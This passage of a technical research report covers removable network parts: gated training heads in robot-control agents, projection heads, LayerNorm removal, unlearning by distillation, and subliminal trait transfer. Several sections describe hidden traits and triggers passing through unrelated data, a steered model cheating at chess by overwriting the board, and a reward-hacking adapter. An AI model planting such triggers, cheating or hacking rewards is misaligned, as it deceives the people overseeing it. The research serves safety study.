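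The experiment with the unrelated adapter suggests that what a model learns can become conditional on an adapter, much as it can on a prompt. A user can type a prompt that resembles the one used in training, but cannot reattach weights that the developer has deleted. Someone who has the deployed weights could still retrain them. Neither Riché and colleagues nor Ward and colleagues ran a relearning test, so it is unknown how quickly retraining would bring the behaviour back.

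## Training aids dropped before deployment

Duplication is desirable when the discarded part is only a training aid, like the second output layer in *Action Shaping*. Chen and colleagues train agents to control simulated robots with that layer always on, so the retained weights are never trained without it. Training this way left the retained weights reliant on the discarded part in the k + d example and in GRAM with core robustness at 1. The robot agents also become reliant on the extra layer, but on most tasks this reliance later fades by itself.

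### A second output layer behind a gate

Developers often add bonus rewards during reinforcement learning to guide an agent. A 1999 theorem describes a kind of bonus that they can remove without changing which behaviour is best. No such theorem covers a correction added to the agent's actions, because different actions lead to different situations.

The network that chooses the actions is the *actor*. Its hidden layers, the *trunk*, turn the state of the robot into a list of features z. A linear output layer, the *base head*, turns the features into an action, μ = Wz + b. Chen and colleagues add a second linear head, h, which reads the same features, and a single learnable number α, the *gate*:

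action = f(μ + αh)

The function f squashes the result into the allowed range. The second head's weights start at zero and the gate starts within 0.01 of zero, so at first the agent behaves like an ordinary one. Training then updates everything together, with no penalty on the gate and no schedule for closing it. At deployment, the developer deletes the second head and the gate.

Another network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward an action will bring. The gate opens when the second head moves the action toward one the critic rates more highly. The push to open fades as the base head approaches the best behaviour, which explains why the gate stops opening but not why it closes again.

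### Why the gate can close without a schedule

Both heads are linear and read the same features, so one head could do the work of both:

μ + αh = (W + αW_h)z + (b + αb_h)

A developer could merge the two heads by hand after training and lose nothing. The experiment tests whether training alone produces the merged state. Chen and colleagues call a correction *expressible* if the base head could reproduce it exactly by changing only its own weights. They call the correction's move into the base head "absorption". This report uses *transfer to the retained weights* instead, because "absorption" in gradient routing refers to the reverse process.

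Replacing d in the k + d example with a gate α times a weight v shows how the transfer works. The prediction is k + αv, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 − k − αv)². If v stays at 0.8, the prediction does not change when α falls by some amount and k rises by 0.8 times that amount.

| α | k | Prediction | Curvature | Error after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.78 | 0.16 |
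| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.28 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.78 | 0.16 |

The loss is zero in every row, so these settings lie on a flat line, and the gradient doesn't move the weights along it. The rows differ in curvature, the sum of the loss's second derivatives, which is 2(1 + α² + v²) here and measures how much random pushes to the weights raise the loss. A push of 0.1 to v changes the prediction by 0.05 when the gate is at 0.5 and has no effect when the gate is closed, so the closed gate is the flattest point on the line.

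Training produces random pushes of this kind because each gradient comes from a small, noisy sample of examples. Earlier mathematical work showed that such noise can slowly move a network along a line of equal loss towards the point where the loss curves least. In the original k + d example, the curvature is the same for every split, so the noise does not drive the network towards any particular one.

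Whole heads have the same kind of flat line, and Chen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the closed gate is its flattest point with respect to the second head's weights. Their Proposition 3 gives the speed of the drift, under much stronger assumptions:

- The trunk is fixed, and none of its features is redundant.
- The loss is a squared error, and training starts from weights that already fit every example exactly.
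- Training is plain gradient descent in very small steps, with fresh random errors added to the targets at each step.

When the gate is nearly closed, it then shrinks exponentially at the rate

c(mS − P) / (1 + ‖W_h‖²)

Here m is the number of values in an action, S is the sum of the features' average squares, P is the average squared output of the second head, and ‖W_h‖² is the sum of its squared weights. The constant c depends on the step size and the noise. The second head's weights shrink too, at a rate of c times the average square of the features they read.

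Suppose there is one action value and 100 uncorrelated features, each with an average square of 1, and the second head's squared weights add up to 0.25. Then S is 100 and P is 0.25, so the gate shrinks at a rate of about 80c and the head at a rate of c. By the time the gate has shrunk to 1% of its starting value, the head has lost about 6% of its size.

The trained agents show a similar pattern. On six tasks, the gate fell by a median of 98% from its peak, while the second head's output before gating kept between 20% and 94% of its own peak. A developer who looked only at the size of the head's weights would overestimate how much the agent relies on that head.

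Most of the assumptions of Proposition 3 don't hold for real agents. The trunk keeps changing, the critic is still learning, and the optimiser is Adam, which rescales each weight's step. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the role of noise in a small simulation that also used Adam. Without noise, the gate kept opening throughout the run. With random batches of 64 examples, it eventually began to close, but the correction was still at 70% of its peak at the end. When they also added random errors to the targets, the gate closed in all three runs.

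In five of six comparisons in the robot agents, the gate closed sooner with small batches, which give noisier gradients, than with large ones. Noise therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation, although the formula for the speed applies only to the idealised case.

### What removing the second head costs

Chen and colleagues trained agents on 20 tasks with two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, for a million steps, with five runs per task. They scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and the best method gets 1. Removing the training aid lowered the score by 0.006 under TD3 and 0.001 under SAC, measured by the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs.

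TD3 agents with the second head also scored 0.077 higher than ordinary TD3 agents in a comparison with three runs per task. That score includes the head's own contribution, but removing the head lowers scores only slightly, which suggests that most of the gain would remain without it.

The interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of the runs, so it excludes some bad failures. Under TD3, deleting the head after a million steps reduced performance by 0.95 on a double-pendulum balancing task and by 0.38 on the single-pendulum version. "Almost nothing" therefore describes the typical result, and each agent still needs to be tested without the head.

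The drop in performance also depends on when the developer deletes the head. On six of the tasks, Chen and colleagues deleted it at four points in each run and averaged the drop over 30 runs per algorithm.

| Point in training | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Correction still growing | 0.015 | −0.003 |
| Correction at its peak | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Correction down to about half its peak | 0.056 | 0.109 |
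| End of training | 0.017 | −0.012 |

The final drops in performance from removing the head are too small to distinguish from zero. Around the peak, the agents clearly did worse without the head. Some of that drop may be due to losing a useful correction that the base head had not yet learned.

### Seven versions of the experiment

Chen and colleagues trained seven versions of the agent on the same six tasks to find out what the transfer requires. The middle column gives the size of the correction at the end of training as a share of its peak. In cells with two figures joined by "and", the first is for TD3 and the second for SAC.

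| Version | Correction left at the end | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Second head sends no gradient to the trunk | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| Second head has its own trunk | 0.55 and 0.68 | 0.22 and 0.55 |
| Trunk and base head frozen from the start | 0.68 and 0.77 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| Nonlinear second head | 0.58 to 0.83 | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| Nonlinear base head | 0.60 and 0.82 | 0.38 and 0.35 |
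| Nonlinear base head plus a linear path | 0.01 | −0.0002 |

Most figures are averages over the six tasks. The drops in performance after removal for the frozen version are interquartile means over all 20 tasks, and the last row gives a median and an interquartile mean.

The frozen version is the least informative because its base head kept its random starting weights and scored only about 0.01 alone, so it could not take over anything. In the second row, cutting the second head's gradient to the trunk made no difference to the transfer, because the second head's output still affected the action the base head trained on. Ghosal and colleagues found that a shared forward pass can create reliance without shared updates, and here it seems to be enough for the transfer too.

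The last two rows give the best evidence for the theory. A nonlinear base head can closely imitate a linear correction but can't reproduce it exactly, so no flat line leads to a closed gate. Adding a linear path to the base head creates such a line. The path starts at zero, so the versions with and without it compute the same function at first. Adding the path left a smaller correction at the end in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, and the interquartile mean of the removal cost fell from 0.296 to about zero.

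Chen and colleagues trained the version with the nonlinear second head for three million steps, and deleting the head still worsened performance by 0.91. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though they can't rule out a transfer that takes far longer.

### The gate as a warning sign

A developer can track the size of the correction αh during training to estimate how much deleting the head will reduce performance. Chen and colleagues consider the head safe to drop if the correction rose and then fell to less than a tenth of its peak. On the tasks that met this test, 7 under TD3 and 13 under SAC, deletion reduced performance by less than 0.001. On the others, it reduced performance by about 0.03. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the remaining correction and the performance drop was 0.61 under TD3 and 0.64 under SAC, so the correction is a useful but far from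 exact predictor.

The share of the peak correction that remains can understate or overstate the effect of deleting it. After the double-pendulum agents had trained for three million steps, the correction had fallen to 5.6% of its peak, but deleting it still reduced performance by 0.49 because the peak was so high that even a small share of it changed the action noticeably. In a humanoid walking task, 18% of the correction remained, but deleting it reduced performance by only 0.004 because the squashing function removed most of the difference. Measuring the correction after squashing works better in such cases.

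An open gate can also be a false sign that deletion will hurt performance. In another version, the second head multiplied the base head's action instead of adding to it. The gate stayed open in 11 of 12 combinations of task and algorithm, but deletion hurt performance much more than in the standard version in only four.

If the gate never opens, deletion is safe, but this doesn't show whether transfer occurred. Under PPO, an algorithm whose critic estimates the value of situations rather than actions, the gate barely moved in 90 of 100 runs. Chen and colleagues also tested 26 Atari games, where agents scored 0.183 after deletion, compared with 0.154 for ordinary agents. The second head was hardly used in 19 of the games, so it is difficult to attribute much of that lead to the head.

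A closed gate does not prove transfer either. In two of three runs of the noisiest simulation, a nonlinear second head faded while the base head learned the task separately. Deleting the second head again did not hurt performance, although the base head had not taken over its work.

The gate is harder to use outside this setting. The modules in GRAM and the adapters in GRAFT have no single learned gate, and they contain nonlinear neurons that the retained weights can't reproduce exactly. The flat-line theory gives no reason for their contents to move into the retained weights, but the retained weights can still learn an unwanted skill directly from the same examples. The gate closing would also mean something different for an unwanted skill. If a virology module had such a gate and it opened and then closed, the developer should suspect that the core had taken over the virology.

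### Projection heads in image models

Developers of image models have long discarded a training aid whose removal improves the model. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which trains a network on images without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping them and changing their colours. The network learns to give the two copies outputs that are similar to each other and different from those for other images.

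The trunk's features pass through a small network, the *projection head*, before the loss is applied, and the developer discards this head after training. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that the features before the head were more than 10 percentage points better for recognising objects than the head's output. They suspected that the loss strips out information, such as colour, that differs between the two copies but may be useful later.

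In *Guillotine Regularization* (2022), Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues put a three-layer projection head on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and trained it with several label-free methods. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classifiers using the trunk's output were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than those using the output of the head's last layer. In an image transformer, the gap between layers was as high as 20 points.

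These figures show which layer's features are most useful. Unlike the figures for *Action Shaping*, they do not measure how well an unchanged network performs after part of it is deleted. The head comes after the trunk, so deleting it changes nothing the trunk computes, and no later part remains to compensate. The new classifier is also trained on the trunk's features, so it can adapt to the missing head.

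Bordes and colleagues attribute the gain from dropping the head to a mismatch between the training task and later use. To test this, they kept SimCLR's loss but treated any two images from the same class as a matching pair, which aligned the training task with classification. On ImageNet, the head's output then became more useful than the trunk's. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour, identified using an earlier model, reduced the trunk's advantage without labels.

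The best place to cut therefore depends on the later task. The trunk was best for ordinary ImageNet classification with SimCLR, but the first layer of the head was best for satellite images and for CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) describes significant improvements from using such heads in supervised training as well. This fits the mismatch explanation if the later task differs from predicting the training labels.

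#### Why the earlier layer can be better

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, analyse a network with one linear layer as the trunk and another as the head. With a suitable starting point, training leads the two layers to scale each feature by the same amount. If the trunk multiplies a feature by γ, so does the head, and the feature is scaled by γ² in the output.

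Suppose training gives one feature a γ of 0.9 and another a γ of 0.3. The first is three times as strong as the second in the trunk, but nine times as strong after the head. A classifier that depends on the second feature will need fewer training examples if it uses the trunk's output rather than the head's.

According to the theory, deleting the head helps when the altered copies disrupt the feature the later task needs, or when that feature is unusually weak or strong in the training images. If training already gives the needed feature enough weight, the head's output can be better than the trunk's. With nonlinear layers, the trunk can also learn features that the head's output lacks. Xue and colleagues found that a fixed rule for reweighting the features performed about as well as the trained head, which supports their explanation. The formula covers only the linear case.

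Newer measurements suggest that the head's representation is more than a degraded version of the trunk's. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) tested models that others had already trained. They showed the models objects cut out of their backgrounds and checked whether objects that often appear together, such as forks and food, had similar representations.

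For the DINO model, the correlation between this similarity and how often the objects appear together was 0.09 in the trunk and 0.33 in the best layer of the head. Accuracy at recognising the object, however, fell from 92.9% in the trunk to 86.0% in the last layer of the head. Aubret and colleagues suggest that the head learns which objects appear together because two crops of one photograph often show different objects.

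With a projection head, adaptation runs in the opposite direction from that in *Action Shaping*. The head specialises in the training task, which leaves the trunk's features more general, and the trunk doesn't have to take over the head's function. After the head is deleted, only the new classifier has to adapt.

### Taking normalisation out of language models

Normalisation layers rescale a language model's internal state and stabilise training, and developers usually keep them in the deployed model. One common type, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's state, divides by the standard deviation, and applies learned scales. Replacing the standard deviation with a constant makes this a fixed linear operation, which the developer can fold into the neighbouring weights.

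Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each removal. The loss typically jumped after a removal and then settled. An extra term in the loss kept the standard deviation of the activations similar across tokens, so that one constant could replace it.

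Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the layers gradually and together. Each layer's output is a mixture:

output = g × normalised state + (1 − g) × state multiplied by fixed scales

A schedule lowers g from 1 to 0 for all the chosen layers at once. Before g starts to fall, the method measures the constant that makes the two terms agree best. The table gives the loss on web text after fine-tuning GPT-2 with each method.

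| GPT-2 size | Normalisation kept | Removed one at a time | Tapered, final layer kept | All layers tapered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Neither approach is better at every model size, and the remaining gap to models that kept normalisation is small. Too little training does not seem to be the only cause, because the gap stayed about the same when Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for longer.

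The average loss can also hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model with its layers removed one at a time had an average loss of 130. Its median loss was only 1.09, against 1.01 for the original model. A few texts, on which the model was far too confident, accounted for nearly all of the increase in the average. Kanavalau and colleagues measured a loss of 2.65 on The Pile for their XL model without any normalisation.

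#### How the retained weights adapt

Here the retained weights have to adapt while the developer removes the layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the internal state for the first token of a text normally grows to a length of about 3,600, far above that of other tokens. After the removal, it stayed between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues saw this change even without the extra loss term, so the network seems to adjust by making its states more similar in size.

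Some neurons instead lost their function when normalisation was removed. GPT-2's "confidence neurons" make its predictions more or less certain by acting through the final normalisation. Ablating three of them raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation, which was also more overconfident than the original. Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' loss of function explains only part of this overconfidence.

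Removing normalisation also helps ablation studies. A common estimate of a head's direct effect, which holds the final rescaling fixed, was off by about 49% on average in the original GPT-2 Small but exact in the version without normalisation. Researchers could use such models to measure how much self-repair remains when rescaling can't contribute to it.

The final normalisation layer is the hardest to remove. Kanavalau and colleagues show that without it, a model can lower its loss by making its logits larger. If the right word has a logit of 2 and the only alternative has 0, the right word gets a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about which word is right. With the final layer in place, scaling up the internal state does not enlarge the logits. Kanavalau and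 colleagues replaced this constraint with a loss term that keeps the size of the state near a fixed target.

They also tapered the layers while training small models from scratch on children's stories. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all but the final normalisation layer raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The largest model then generated text up to 1.18 times as fast. These models are too small to show whether the same schedule would work for pretraining a modern language model.

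The schedule serves the same purpose here as gradient noise does in *Action Shaping*. No fixed linear operation can reproduce division by each token's own standard deviation, so the retained weights cannot exactly replace the layer. If the rule from the robot agents carries over, a freely learned gate would probably stay open here, so the developer has to close it while the rest of the network is still training.

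## Distillation as a route for behaviour and as a test of removal

Deleting a component destroys its weights, but other weights can still learn its behaviour from the network's outputs. *Distillation* trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain much more information. With probabilities, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

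KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum is over all tokens. The loss is zero only when p equals q for every token.

Developers sometimes use distillation to make a removable part unnecessary. *Nemotron Elastic* did this by training the smaller models to match the full model's probabilities. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to steer a main model away from text it should forget. It then trains the main model to match the combined output of all three, so the auxiliary models are no longer needed.

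Distillation can also fail to transfer an ability. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it has no direct access to any ability that is stored in the teacher's weights but never appears in those outputs.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to match an English-only model's outputs, but it still relearned Korean quickly afterwards. They also trained a student with random starting weights to match the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

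A developer who already had a perfect English-only model would deploy it, so Lee and colleagues next used imperfect teachers. They started with the bilingual model and a 300-million-parameter model that could do arithmetic, and applied RMU, MaxEnt or gradient difference to each. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget data and lowers it on retain data.

They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student of the same design, for as many steps as the original training. The distillation data included Korean text throughout, but the teacher's predictions on it were almost useless. After MaxEnt, the teacher's loss had risen from 3.47 to 12.38 on Korean, close to the 12.45 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, but only from 4.94 to 4.99 on English.

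For the relearning test, Lee and colleagues retrained each model on forget data for 500 steps, at ten learning rates, and reported the fastest recovery at each point. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher itself was poor. It got 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks. Distillation copies whatever the teacher does, including its mistakes and any unwanted ability that still shows. *DUET* (2026) similarly reports that copying all the behaviour of a teacher that unlearning had badly damaged gave poor forgetting and a large loss of general knowledge.

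The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation step needed none. But the method takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train a second model from scratch.

### Where the leftover ability was stored

The two students that copied the English-only model had nearly the same outputs but different starting weights. The ability that one of them quickly regained must therefore have been in the weights it inherited, in a form that barely affected the outputs.

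The network from the relearning section, which predicts g × kᵢ for fact i, shows how this can happen. Suppose unlearning sets the shared gate g to 0 and leaves every kᵢ at 1. A new student whose weights all start at 0.1 already predicts only 0.01 for each fact, so learning to output the teacher's zeros hardly changes it. Retraining on fact 1 brings fact 2 back to 0.79 in the teacher but to at most 0.1 in the student, because the teacher's zeros contain no information about the facts stored in the kᵢ.

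The experiment doesn't show which weights stored the Korean, or in what form. When a component has been discarded, a new network trained by distillation is a useful comparison. If the retained weights relearn an ability much faster than a new student trained on the same outputs, the difference comes from what the retained weights still store.

### Adding noise before distilling

Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). Instead of starting with a random student, they damage a copy of the unlearned model and use distillation to repair it:

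damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 gives an entirely new one. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gets a little noise. Distillation continues until the copy recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data or has gone through the pretraining data once.

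They scored a model's robustness by where its result in the relearning test fell between the unlearned model's (0) and the filtered model's (1). If retraining brings the unlearned model to 80% on the forbidden task, the filtered model to 20% and the UNDO model to 50%, the robustness is 0.5. More damage gave more robustness but took longer to repair. In the language task, the gain was roughly proportional to the computation, and an α of 0.2 already helped, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than how far the old weights shrank.

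At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as training on filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation. That figure applies only if the developer already has the original model.

UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, when tested with WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. It still slowed relearning, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The table gives scores on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%.

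| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to train the model, whereas an α of 0.6 had needed 35% of the pretraining data in the language task and 20% in arithmetic. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the method works on a large model with enough data.

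### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn traits from a teacher that aren't visible in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too, an effect the researchers called *subliminal learning*. It worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but failed when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

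They also ran a smaller experiment on a network that classifies handwritten digits and has some spare outputs with no task. They trained the teacher on digits in the normal way. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits far better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment and found that the effect required shared starting weights.

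Suppose a network has a hidden value w, a task output of w, and a spare output of 2w. Training on the task moves w from 0 to 0.5, so the spare output moves from 0 to 1. A student with the same output weights, trained only to give a spare output of 1, must also reach w = 0.5, so it gets the task right. If the student's spare output is −2w instead, it ends at w = −0.5 and gets the task wrong.

### The one-step theorem

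Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single small step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that turned them into the teacher. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the student's training data changes with each weight. Near θ₀, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. With squared error and a learning rate of η, one gradient step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

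Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, whatever data the student trains on, and it is positive if the teacher's outputs on those data changed. If the teacher's change came from a small gradient step on some task, the student's step also reduces the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged.

The proof requires both models to start from the same weights. If they don't, most of the gap between their outputs is unrelated to Δ. The proof also covers only one step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, and later steps start from weights that the two models no longer share. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over many steps.

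### When transfer occurs

Shared starting weights help a great deal in passing behaviour from teacher to student, but they are not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that favoured one animal in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in starting weights, in the order of the training data, or in both. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

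| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A random student is therefore a strong but perhaps imperfect barrier. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which traits transferred between models when the training questions covered a broad range of topics.

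The papers disagree about which training methods produce transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized LoRA adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A model fine-tuned with the standard Qwen system prompt chose the wolf up to 50.4% of the time under that prompt, but at most 19.9% under a ChatGPT prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when training all the weights, though only in a much smaller model. So an adapter isn't required, but transfer is easy to miss with the wrong settings.

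Distillation can pass more than simple preferences to a student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while a student from a different model family did not improve. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's.

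Filtering the text may not prevent this transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in another model family. Earlier work had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

### The imitation route to duplication

Subliminal learning suggests another way for retained weights to acquire what a discarded component does. Suppose the full network writes some text, and the retained weights then train on it with the component off. In the k + d example with both weights at 0.5, the full network outputs 1, so k alone learns to output 1 and takes over everything d did. If the text openly shows the unwanted behaviour, this is ordinary learning, and a filter might stop it. But harmless text from the full network could have a similar effect.

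This is an inference, since no published experiment seems to have tested it on a component that trained alongside the retained weights. The one-step theorem doesn't settle it either, because it concerns a change in weights that both models have, while here the full network differs from the retained weights only by having additional weights. Training the retained weights to match the full network on number sequences could in principle leave the answers to virology questions unchanged.

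The nearest evidence comes from steering vectors, which are also missing from the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's internal state, had the model write number sequences, then removed the vector and fine-tuned the same model on those sequences. The student's internal state shifted in the vector's direction, even when the vector was random. Its behaviour changed only if adding the vector directly would have changed it. The effect was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights.

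Dubiński and colleagues did something similar with a harmful behaviour. They found a steering vector that made a model cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. They then trained students on the steered model's number sequences, using its token probabilities. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of models steered with random vectors tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

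In both experiments, a network with a removable part taught the same network without it, which is very close to the case of a discarded component. But the researchers added the vector to a finished model, so the other weights had never adapted to it. A module with millions of weights may also have effects that a student can't learn from unrelated text as easily as it learns the effect of a single direction.

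The route also depends on a mismatch between the parts that are on when the text is written and those that are on when the network trains on it. If a network trains on its own text with the same parts on, it is already the best predictor of that text, and the updates cancel out on average. Ward and colleagues avoid the mismatch in their reinforcement-learning runs by keeping the same adapters on when the model makes an attempt and when it learns from it. Rewards make the model favour some attempts over others, but the advantages of the attempts that update the kept adapter sum to zero within each group, so training does not push the model to copy its attempts in general. This may be one reason the 8-billion-parameter model hacked so rarely after deletion. A developer who reused ordinary attempts as anchor data to save effort would lose this protection.

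The same risk arises if a developer deletes part of a network and then repairs what remains by distilling the full network into it. This is a natural way to restore wanted skills, but the teacher still has the unwanted part switched on. Switching that part off in the teacher removes the risk, but it also gives the teacher the damage that the repair was meant to fix.

### An experiment to test it

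A direct test could start with a network whose removable component holds a capability or behaviour that is easy to measure, such as GRAM's virology module or GRAFT's hacking adapter. The network would generate answers to the same unrelated prompts with the component on and with it off, and a filter would remove any visible trace of what the component holds. The researchers would then train only the retained weights on each set of answers, from the same starting point each time, and test them with the component deleted.

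| Parts on while writing | Parts on while training | Result if the weights imitate the component |
|---|---|---|
| Retained weights and component | Retained weights only | The behaviour increases |
| Retained weights only | Retained weights only | No change |
| Retained weights and component | Retained weights and component | Little or no change |
| Retained weights and an unrelated component | Retained weights only | No change in this behaviour |

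A model from another family should also train on the text written with the component on. If it picks up the behaviour equally well, the filter probably missed something readable.

The retained weights could hold a copy of the virology knowledge that doesn't yet show in the model's outputs, so the test should include retraining the model on some virology facts and checking whether it recovers others. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) offers a more sensitive measure, the cosine similarity between the teacher's steering vector and the average shift in the student's internal state. For a trained component, researchers could replace the steering vector with the average shift caused by switching the component on.

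A negative result would mean little unless transfer had a fair chance of occurring. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples. The researchers should use at least that many, train on the teacher's full probabilities as well as its text, and try both adapters and full training. They should also check that a steering vector passes to the student under the same settings. If the vector passed but the component's behaviour did not, that would be good evidence that imitation is a minor route to duplication.
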